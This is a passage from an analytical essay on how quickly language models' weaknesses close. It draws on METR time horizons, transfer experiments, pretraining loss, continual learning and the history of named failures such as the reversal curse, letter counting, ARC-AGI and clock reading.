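METR applied this to nine existing benchmarks, mostly without running new experiments. Where METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it assumed the same β and solved for h, so individual estimates are rough. On science questions, competition mathematics and programming, the leading models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web page, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubled about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling around every 20 months.

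The rate of improvement matters more than the size of the gap. Suppose a model's horizon is 100 minutes in programming and two minutes in using a computer. Reaching 100 minutes in computer use takes about 23 months if that horizon doubles every four months, but more than nine years if it doubles every 20 months. Programming will also have improved by then, so the model's abilities will still be uneven. But a competent person's ability stays the same, so a weakness measured against that person disappears.

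METR found no domain in which progress was slowing. But it warns that benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy for developers to train on, and that researchers may choose to build them where progress is about to happen. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appeared in the benchmarks. The self-driving result shows that rates of progress can differ between domains by a factor of five or more.

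Todd's survey covers tasks that METR's comparison left out. In a Redwood Research benchmark, experts and models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On the company Harvey's test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent in November. Todd also reports that about a fifth of books in 2026 were more than a quarter AI-generated, and that these books brought in about 10 percent of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. He acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

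METR's more recent tests show how both sides can be right about the same task. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. They also asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. That result describes their level in November 2026, whereas Todd's forecast of parity in 2028 is based on how fast such scores have risen.

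Todd's evidence makes it hard to believe that progress on hard-to-check work has stalled overall, but it is much weaker evidence that these gaps close without targeted training. Laboratories pay for training tasks written by lawyers, and the spreadsheets that Patel complains about are common in RL environments. Ng's laborious process would therefore also produce rising scores in law and finance. The philosophy benchmark is better evidence, because few customers would pay for a model that grades arguments in decision theory, so developers have less reason to train for it.

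### Experiments on transfer

An experiment can separate transfer from targeted training because researchers choose the training data. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that developers had trained for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. But these models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. The versions trained by RL generalised well to other tasks, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities.

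The method of training therefore matters as much as the subject. A model trained to imitate solutions shifts towards the style of the text it copies, while RL mostly reinforces things the model could already do occasionally, so it changes the rest of the model's behaviour less. This weakens a common argument against transfer, since some of the open models that transferred poorly had learned by imitation.

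How far training carries over to other tasks also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) assembled 92,000 automatically checkable examples from mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables of data. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they practised in other domains, but they made meaningful gains in logic, simulation and tables only when they practised those tasks directly. The researchers explain that pretraining text contains plenty of mathematics, code and science, so practice elsewhere can bring out skills the models already have. If that is right, transfer will be weakest on the sort of task that Reed worries about, where pretraining text contains little of the work itself.

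*Breaking Barriers* (2025) reached a similar result by comparing open models before and after RL, and by training models on one domain at a time and testing them on others. Gains were large on tasks that resembled the training but inconsistent elsewhere, and they could vanish where a domain required a different pattern of reasoning. In 2026, Jin and colleagues reported a more favourable result from environment duels. A model with 27 billion parameters improved on other tests after practising on small interactive programs.

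The experiments contradict both the claim that RL teaches only the tasks practised and the hope that enough training on mathematics will fix every weakness. But they used open models much smaller than the leading ones, and most trained them on a narrow set of tasks. A laboratory that trains on thousands of varied environments may get more transfer than any of these experiments measured.

Results from the leading laboratories don't separate the effect of general progress from that of targeted training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. But OpenAI chose the tasks o3 was trained on, and outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came on other tasks.

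### Better pretraining

Pretraining comes closest to general progress, because it isn't aimed at any one task. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that the many techniques developers use mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. If so, better prediction should raise performance on many tasks at once, including some that no developer has thought about.

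Researchers measure this with pretraining loss or the closely related perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year before the change and about 14 percent a year after it.

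The impression that models now advance one patch at a time may partly reflect the slow period before the acceleration, when one large developer made little general improvement. Mowshowitz observes from OpenAI's chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Patel wrote in December 2025, at the end of that period. The impression could be out of date if pretraining keeps improving.

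There are reasons not to rely on the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) proposes a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up and will end. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of text was small.

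Loss is also only loosely linked to useful skills. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out everything RL adds. Two broader measures of capability, ECI and MCI, show no break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's data. As a possible explanation, METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models.

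None of these figures concerns macrophages. A model that predicts OpenAI's code better may also have learned more biology, but it still hasn't learned how one laboratory stains its slides. No pretraining text contains that information, so someone has to supply it, however well the model learns from the text.

### Learning on the job

A colleague could train a new technician in the biologist's laboratory in an hour by showing them some typical dots and some deceptive ones and correcting their first attempts. At $50 an hour each, that would cost $100. If a model could learn from the same hour instead of needing a training pipeline, the cost would be the colleague's $50 plus some computing. In the break-even rule, F would fall from $4,000 to little more than $50, and the fix would pay for itself after about 720 dots, or roughly two weeks of work.

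Researchers call this continual learning, meaning that a model keeps improving from experience after its release. It would lower the cost of fixing small weaknesses more than cheaper environments could, because the fixed cost of each new task would fall close to that of briefing an employee. A weakness that matters to only one laboratory would then be worth fixing. Patel adds that copies of a model could share what they learn. He credits Beren Millidge with suggesting that specialised agents might do jobs throughout the economy and bring their lessons back to a central model.

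Users can already give a model written instructions and examples. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of Engram says people now handle such problems by giving the model a very long prompt and spending hours reorganising it. She recommends instead changing the model itself with the kind of training pipeline that laboratories use, an approach in which her company has an interest.

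Written notes are cheap to produce, but the model has to read them again each time it uses them. Suppose the biologist's notes and examples fill 20,000 tokens, at an invented price of $3 per million. If the model read them for every dot, that would cost six of the seven cents saved. If it read them once for each batch of 100 dots, the cost per dot would fall to less than a tenth of a cent. Notes therefore suit work that comes in batches. They also let a company avoid giving its private knowledge to the developer for training.

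Patel doubts that notes can replace practice. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving written advice to the next student, who has never played. Mowshowitz answers that a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of advice and use tools, and that the teacher can bring back the same student in the same state as often as needed. He also thinks critics compare a model that someone has spent a few hours writing prompts for with an employee who took years to train. He accepts a language model's estimate that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little less than half of that learning on the job.

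His point about effort is fair, but that effort also costs money. If a company has to spend weeks arranging notes and tools before the model is useful, its F is still far above the price of a briefing. There is now a cheaper option for the slides. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that the model could run a small training loop by itself for some of Patel's tasks, and that developers just hadn't offered this as an easy-to-use feature. The biologist would need about 83 minutes, or $69 of her time, to label 1,000 dots for such a loop. The $4,000 for an engineer may already be too high, since models can now complete many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The example remains stronger for tasks where nobody can label the right answer, and Patel says such judgements come up a hundred times a day.

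Greenblatt divides the remaining difference between models and people into two quantities. One is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from each experience. The other is how reliably a learner can judge whether its own attempt went well, even once it starts optimising for that judgment. He thinks models are worse than people at both but improving, so he sees no difference in kind. The newsletter Interconnects likewise predicts that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from the way people learn at work.

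Models haven't reached that point. Patel predicted in December 2025 that laboratories would soon release something they would call continual learning, but that matching people might take another five to ten years. METR's time horizons don't contradict him, because METR designs its tasks to need little background. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or an outside contractor, and an employee who already knows the project could often do it faster. Even a horizon of 27 hours doesn't measure how much a model would improve after a month on the same job.

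### Observations that would favour each side

The most direct test would be for a laboratory to train two versions of a model, one of them without any legal environments. If that version came close to the other on legal work, most of the improvement would be due to transfer. If it stayed near the level of the previous model, Ng's and Reed's account would be right for law, and probably for other professions with little automatic grading. Only a large developer could afford this test at full scale, and the developer would also have to remove legal tasks from general datasets.

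Outsiders could keep a set of small, unusual tasks private and test each new model on them. The tasks could use slides from a single laboratory or the filing rules of one office. Steady improvement on tasks that no developer had seen would favour Todd's view. If scores stayed flat over several generations while public benchmarks in the same field rose, that would favour Ruthenis's view that models have separate points of competence. Computer use would be a poor test, even though METR's figures imply that models are catching up rapidly there, because AI laboratories have bought hundreds of imitation websites for models to practise on.

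A laboratory could test learning on the job by giving a model and a new technician the same hour of instruction, then comparing their mistakes that day and a month later. If the model kept up without an engineer's help, Patel's example would no longer describe a lasting weakness. If it matched the technician on the first day but fell behind over the month, general progress would have fixed the weakness in learning from initial instruction, but not in learning from the work that follows.

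The laboratories' spending on new training environments is further evidence, though ambiguous. If it fell while models kept improving at unfamiliar work, that would suggest developers no longer needed to teach each skill separately. Continued growth would fit Patel's view, but it could also happen if skills transfer well and customers will pay for the last few points of accuracy.

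## What became of the weaknesses named in earlier years?

Critics and researchers have published lists of language models' failures for years. Later models have attempted many of the same tasks, so the old lists give a rough record of how long weaknesses last after being named and what removes them.

### Facts learned in one direction

A language model trained on a sentence such as "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space" often can't say who the first woman in space was, though a person could. Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported this weakness in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 on facts about fictitious celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each, and then asked it which celebrity fitted a description. GPT-3 answered correctly 96.7 percent of the time when the training sentences put the description first. When the sentences put the name first, it never answered correctly,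 and it gave the right name no more probability than a random one. Changing the size of the model didn't help, nor did adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders. But a model can easily reverse a sentence that is in its prompt.

The effect also seemed to appear in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. The gap has since narrowed. On a different set of questions in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of facts asked directly and 74 percent asked in reverse. Models did better on reversed questions when they could think first. They also recognised the right answer to a reversed question at least as easily as to a direct one, which suggests that they had stored the connection but had trouble retrieving it.

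The original failure to learn remains, however. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, which still scored close to zero on reversed facts after ordinary next-token training. Hiding parts of each sentence and training the model to fill them in raised the score to 45 percent on fictitious celebrities, but only if the hidden parts sometimes included the name that the reversed question would ask for. Inside the model, the two directions looked like separate memories, so the training had apparently added the second fact without teaching the model to reverse the first. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise found that showing a model both orders removed most of the failures.

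GPT-5 probably does well on famous people because the internet states many facts about them in both orders. A fact that a company's records state once, in one order, may still be hard to recall in the reverse order. The easiest fix then is to put the record in the prompt.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

By mid-2024, users of OpenAI's forum were complaining that ChatGPT miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) traces the error to how software splits text into tokens. The usual method builds tokens from chunks of text that occur often, so a model might receive "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", each represented by a number. The model can count the Rs only if it has learned how each chunk is spelled. Writing the word out one letter at a time or running a line of code avoids the problem.

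Two years after people first discussed the question of how many Rs are in "strawberry", leading models answered it correctly. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that slight changes to the question could still make them fail in November 2025. Gemini failed when the word had an extra R and the question included a confusing remark in brackets. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 failed on other variants. The paper also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. Its examples show that a model can pass the famous version of a test and still have the underlying weakness. They don't show how often models miscount, because they came from a few deliberate attempts to cause mistakes.

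### Puzzles with many steps

In *What can LLMs never do?*, an April 2024 essay on his blog Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan observed that models kept solving problems people had called impossible for them, yet still failed at questions that seemed simple. *Llm Cannot* (2024), a page of notes on the essay, lists Wordle, sudoku and small word grids among the failures. Another was Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies at every turn according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive.

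Krishnan blamed what he called goal drift, in which the system starts doing the wrong things as more steps are added (quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution, 2024). Even rare errors can ruin an answer that takes many steps. Following a 10-by-10 Game of Life for five turns, for example, takes 500 updates. A model that gets each update right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, finishes without an error in 0.7 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds in 61 percent. A task can therefore look impossible for a long time and then become feasible after a small improvement in reliability.

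According to the notes on Krishnan's essay, models also can't stop, reason and revisit earlier answers, and chain of thought only partly fixes this. Five months after the essay, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1. A model that writes code can also use a short program to solve sudoku or run the Game of Life.

Without such help, sudoku was still hard in 2026 for most of the models that Belotti and colleagues tested. But they presented the puzzles as images and set a tight token limit, so the result is weak evidence of how a leading model would do with a typed puzzle and a higher limit.

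### Does size remove errors?

In 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus published a list of mistakes made by GPT-2. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that GPT-3 no longer made many of them, and argued that such errors would keep disappearing as models grew larger. Marcus replied that correcting particular examples didn't eliminate the kind of error they illustrated.

That month Alexander also bet a reader $100 that image generators would learn composition, which means putting the right objects in the right relation to one another. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 was bad at this. The bet used five descriptions, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if a model drew at least three of the five scenes correctly by June 2025, with ten attempts at each. He claimed victory after three months with pictures from Google's Imagen,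 but readers disputed the result and the bet continued. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gained image generation in March 2025, met the terms.

Alexander was right that the weakness would disappear, but the result doesn't establish that increased size was the reason. GPT-4o generated images inside the language model, whereas DALL-E 2 was a separate system with a different design. Several things changed at once, and nobody ran a comparison to isolate the effect of size.

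The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize tested the effect of size more directly. In 2022 they invited people to submit tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, and they gave awards to 11. In one of these tasks, hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether a gamble was a good decision. Suppose somebody takes a bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $100 and a 10 percent chance of winning $5, and wins. Taking the bet was still a bad decision, because it loses $89.50 on average. Larger models were more likely to judge such bets by the outcome.

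Researchers at Google then tried all 11 tasks on PaLM, a model trained with about five times as much computing as any in the contest. Accuracy still fell with size on only four tasks, while on six it fell and then recovered in the largest models. The researchers suggested that a small model guesses, a medium-sized one learns a plausible but wrong method, and a large one learns the right method. This explanation would fit hindsight neglect, since noticing that somebody won is easier than working out an average. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered all the hindsight neglect questions correctly.

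These results favour Alexander on most of the tasks and show that a downward trend can reverse outside the range researchers have measured. But performance on four tasks was still getting worse with the largest model tested. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning also helped, so a developer didn't always need a larger model.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each task gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, says that the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the tasks with a program that searched through combinations of simple operations.

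The best contest score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during 2024 (ARC Prize, 2024), and in December OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent outside the contest. According to the technical report, the breakthrough came from reasoning before answering, and in March 2026 models that did not reason this way still did badly on this first test, despite years of growth in size.

The second test, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used harder rules, so that tasks took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning contest score of 24 percent, at a computing cost of 20 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner scored 91.25 percent and four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize.

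Some of these later entries show how the gap closed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. Several agents independently wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another agent revised their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than any single one. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. A model that small has little general knowledge, so targeted training can evidently achieve a lot on these puzzles.

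The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that leading models had such training too. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful attempts. The foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in a grid by the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to them, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but many ARC-AGI tasks are public, so it could have seen them without Google generating puzzles in bulk.

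The third test, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people needed, and a system that matches people on every game level gets 100 percent. The best model scored 0.51 percent at launch and 7.78 percent in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

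Part of this weakness came from the scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a new scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol that kept the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it became too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official scaffold, but Sol completed all six levels with the new one. Zeng and colleagues used a scaffold that made models write each game's rules as a program, test it and plan with it. With this scaffold, unchanged models scored about 99 percent on the public games.

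The models improved as well. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the official scaffold and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The whole test cost about $19,000 with OpenAI's scaffold, compared with $26,000 with the official one. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions than models, but with OpenAI's scaffold, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. By December, Faisal reports, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 percent with the official scaffold, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with OpenAI's.

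### How long the weaknesses lasted

The table gives the first and latest results for each weakness. The conditions often changed between the two.

| Weakness | Who named it, and when | First result | Later result | What narrowed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed facts | Berglund and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4: 33% reversed, 79% direct | GPT-5: 74% reversed, 82.9% direct | Probably training text with both orders; longer reasoning |
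| Counting letters | ChatGPT users, by mid-2024 | Wrong count for "strawberry" | "Strawberry" right, some variants wrong (November 2025) | Targeted training, longer reasoning or a tool |
| Sudoku | Krishnan, April 2024 | Failed | 25% of small puzzles shown as images (average of 23 models, 2026) | Longer reasoning or a tool |
| Wordle and the Game of Life | Krishnan, April 2024 | Failed | No comparable score | Longer reasoning or a tool |
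| Image composition | Alexander, June 2022 | DALL-E 2 failed | GPT-4o met the terms of the bet (2025) | A new design, possibly size |
| Tasks that got worse with size | Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022–23 | Accuracy fell with size on 11 tasks | Accuracy still fell on 4 of 11 (PaLM) | Larger models, worked examples, longer reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Chollet, 2019 | 20% (2020) | 87.5% (o3, 2024) | Longer reasoning |
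| ARC-AGI-2 | ARC Prize, March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 91.25% (2026 contest) | Agents that write programs, targeted training |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize, March 2026 | 0.51% | 81.2% with the official scaffold, 100% with OpenAI's | Better scaffolds and better models |

Seven cases have dates clear enough for a rough estimate of how long such weaknesses last. In five, a model eventually reached the test's target or got nearly everything right. Hindsight neglect lasted about six months after the prize's first awards, and the weakness in image composition lasted 33 months. The weaknesses measured by the three ARC-AGI tests lasted about 61, 20 and six months. The other two weaknesses remained when researchers last checked. Difficulty learning reversed facts had lasted at least 31 months by April 2026, and difficulty counting letters in unfamiliar variants had lasted at least 17 months by November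 2025.

The five closed cases lasted a median of 20 months. That figure understates how long weaknesses last because it excludes the two cases that are still open. The standard correction, a Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each open case as lasting at least until its last check, which raises the median to 33 months. With only seven cases, neither figure is reliable.

Later ARC-AGI tests lasted less time than earlier ones, which is consistent with accelerating progress. But developers had also learned what this kind of test required, and many more people were working on such tests by 2026.

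### Does passing a published test prove anything?

Kaj Sotala argued in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) that later success on a task models were reported to fail would not prove anything about their general ability. In one of his examples, a sliding puzzle with six pieces and three empty squares, Claude Sonnet 3.7 made illegal moves and lost track of pieces, even though it wrote that it had checked its answer several times. Other models did not follow an instruction to ask only one question at a time, or repeatedly lost at tic-tac-toe in the same way.

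Sotala thought language models could learn each of these tasks with a little training, and that laboratories might provide it after reading his post. He was worried because none of the models' existing training had carried over to tasks this simple. He wrote that he wouldn't change his mind at all if a future model passed every test he had listed.

His argument is sound for the exact puzzles he published, as long as a laboratory might have trained on them. Suppose a model with better general reasoning would solve the published puzzle 95 percent of the time, while a model with no such improvement would solve it 80 percent of the time because somebody had probably patched it. A success then multiplies the odds in favour of general improvement by only 95/80, or about 1.2. Now suppose the unimproved model would solve a new variant only 20 percent of the time. Success on that variant multiplies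 the odds by 95/20, or 4.75. (All these figures are invented.)

A commenter on the post also recommended tests that generate new or randomised questions. The strawberry variants are an informal test of this kind, and in 2025 they exposed a patch. The private ARC-AGI games are a more systematic test. No developer had seen those particular games, so Astra's high score can't come from remembering their solutions.

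Variants don't fully settle the matter. The same commenter pointed out that nobody has a principled way to decide which questions lie outside the experience of a model trained on much of the internet. A laboratory could also train a model on thousands of games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. The model would then learn a whole family of games, which is more than a patch but less than a general ability to learn. The distinction hardly matters to someone whose own task belongs to that family.

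Sotala's own examples soon went out of date. Commenters reported that o1, o3 and o4-mini all solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program, and o1 was already available when he published. Claude had done the same in one of Sotala's tests, after he asked it how to approach such puzzles in general. It had the abilities it needed but hadn't used them unprompted. Sotala had been 70 percent confident that reasoning models would leave the overall picture unchanged, and after the discussion he lowered that to 30 percent at most.

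He had also predicted that models would produce few novel results. They have since contributed to major discoveries in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Faisal credits to Levent Alpöge working with Claude. Mathematical proofs can be checked, so these successes don't settle his doubts about judgement and consistency in work such as fiction.

### Which weaknesses get onto a list

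Most of the failures in the table can be shown with a short prompt, and a program or a person can quickly check the answer. This makes them easy to publish and also easy to train away, because developers can generate and grade practice tasks with little effort. Weaknesses in negotiating a contract or managing a nervous client rarely appear on such lists, since showing them would take weeks and people would disagree about the result. The lifetimes above are therefore little evidence of how long such weaknesses will last.

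Famous failures also attract people who want to fix them. ARC Prize offered more than $1 million in 2024 and drew 1,430 teams. It knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on the test, and it heard from several large laboratories that had begun their own efforts. By 2026 its two contests had 8,466 teams. There is no prize for getting models to recognise one laboratory's macrophages, so that weakness could last much longer even if it were technically easier to fix.

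Chance also makes named weaknesses look shorter-lived. Suppose a model gets each of 1,000 easy questions right 90 percent of the time, at random. If a critic publishes the 100 or so questions it missed, the next model will get about 90 of them right, even if it is no better. A critic can avoid this by asking each question several times before calling it a weakness.

The median also depends on which cases are included. Adding Sotala's sliding puzzle to the seven cases above, with a lifetime of zero, would lower the corrected median from 33 months to 20. For a fairer record, researchers would draw tasks at random from a wide range of work before anyone knew which ones models would fail, then follow all of them, including those nobody found interesting enough to fix.

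## Which weaknesses remain in late 2026, and is cost the reason?

Researchers used to find weaknesses with short written questions that were easy to grade and that experts answered better than models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this method obsolete. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed useful for an unusually long time, but models now do so well on it that their scores are no longer very informative. Epoch AI expects researchers to keep finding weaknesses if they use pictures, set much longer tasks, or ask for work that is hard to grade.

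In a picture-based test, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA kit, gave models the manual, and asked at which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40 percent right in May 2026. The staff did not carefully measure how well people do, but their informal trials suggested that people need well under half an hour for the task.

Trick questions are becoming less useful for finding weaknesses in language models. Some models advised people who wanted their car cleaned to walk to a nearby car wash, but Epoch AI's reviewer found such failures increasingly rare and doubted that they matter much in practice. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions, nine people without special training averaged 83.7 percent and Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent. The test's makers have since crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

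### Clocks and gauges

Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, in September 2025. According to Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, five people read 89.1 percent of its 180 clock faces correctly, while the best of 11 models read 13.3 percent correctly. The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, the weakest models missed by about three hours, which is what random guessing would produce on a 12-hour dial.

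Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported a best model score of 50.1 percent. By September, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7 percent, compared with 90.7 percent for people. The gap between the best model and people shrank from 76 points to 24 in a year.

Targeted training on clocks is cheap, because a program can draw any number of them and label each with the correct time. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 further on 300 images of each of three kinds of clock. Its average error fell from 232 to 34 seconds on ordinary clocks and from 1,381 to 784 seconds on clocks with distorted faces. On clocks with thin, arrow-headed hands, it fell only from 3,727 to 2,894 seconds. On these, the model often mistook the hour hand for the minute hand, probably because it had learned to tell them apart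 by thickness.

Models are also bad at reading instruments other than clocks. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on pressure gauges, rulers, water meters and other instruments. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2 percent of the photographs correctly. It named the right unit 96.2 percent of the time, so it usually identified the instrument but misjudged the pointer's position. Detailed instructions on how to read each instrument raised its score by only 1.6 points.

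Longer reasoning narrowed many of the gaps on earlier lists of failures, but it did little for this one in 2025. A model can't work out a pointer's position by reasoning if it never saw the pointer accurately. Lin and colleagues found almost no gain from letting models think before answering. An older leaderboard on ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* shows the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scoring 39.4 percent and the version trained to reason scoring 14.4 percent.

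Lin and colleagues also generated 3,900 images of instruments and used them to train a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with reinforcement learning (RL). Its score on generated images rose from 10.9 to 35.2 percent, but its score on photographs rose only from 14.6 to 19.7 percent. Training the model to imitate correct answers made it worse on photographs. RL did no noticeable damage to other skills, so the problem wasn't interference with them. A larger language model didn't help either when the part that processes images stayed the same size.

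In *State Beyond Appearance*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside such a model. They compared its internal representations of many clock images and found that lighting and camera angle affected them too much, while the representations of 12:00 and 12:01 were nearly alike. Extra training raised the share of cases in which a clock image and the one represented most similarly showed the same time from 77 to 90 percent. This suggests that developers can reduce the weakness by improving how the model represents images, which costs more than adding clock pictures but should help with many other visual tasks.

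OpenAI may have done something of this kind. *GPT-5.6 Sol 视觉能力暴涨三倍* (钟, 2026) describes tests by the computer-vision company Roboflow in which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.2 for drawing boxes around objects, up from 13.8 for GPT-5.5. Its accuracy at counting rose from 64.9 to 73 percent. The model also leads ClockBench, so its clock reading probably improved along with its vision in general. But its accuracy at picking out one item from a document, such as the date on an invoice, fell from 87.6 to 82.5 percent.

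Running cost isn't the obstacle to using models to read gauges, since Sol costs about 2.5 cents an image, while a worker paid $30 an hour who needs ten seconds costs about eight cents. Existing specialised programs are no substitute, because the two that Lin and colleagues tested did worse than the leading general models on unfamiliar dials. However, a factory can replace a dial with a digital sensor that sends its reading to a computer, which limits the value of a model that reads dials better. An inspector who has to read other people's old equipment doesn't have that option.

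The rapid rise shows that clock reading could be improved beyond its 2025 level. Neglect best explains why it was so poor, because practice material cost almost nothing and, as Hu and colleagues note, the open model Molmo already had its own synthetic clock dataset. The last 24 points are harder to explain, because even though few people would pay for better clock reading alone, many would pay for vision precise enough to provide it.

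Image generators have a related weakness. Advertisers nearly always set watches to 10:10, and the generators copy the habit. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 20 current models to draw three clocks showing three given times. All three were correct in 34 percent of images. Describing the position of the hands in words didn't help, but adding a drawing of a correct dial raised the figure to 75 percent. A scaffold could supply such a drawing with a few lines of code, so users can avoid much of this weakness without retraining the model.

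Models also fail at visual tasks that don't involve measuring. In *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), Elorian showed models a photograph of library shelves and asked whether two more white books would fit. There was room in the existing gaps, but Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra got this wrong every time in three attempts each. The same models described the taut chains on a horse-drawn plough as slack. Elorian chose these examples to show failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often models fail. But the errors aren't random, since three companies' models made the same ones repeatedly.

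### Languages with little text

Comparing languages could be the best test of whether cost explains a weakness. Translating a letter takes much the same skill in every language, but the number of customers ranges from a few hundred to more than a billion.

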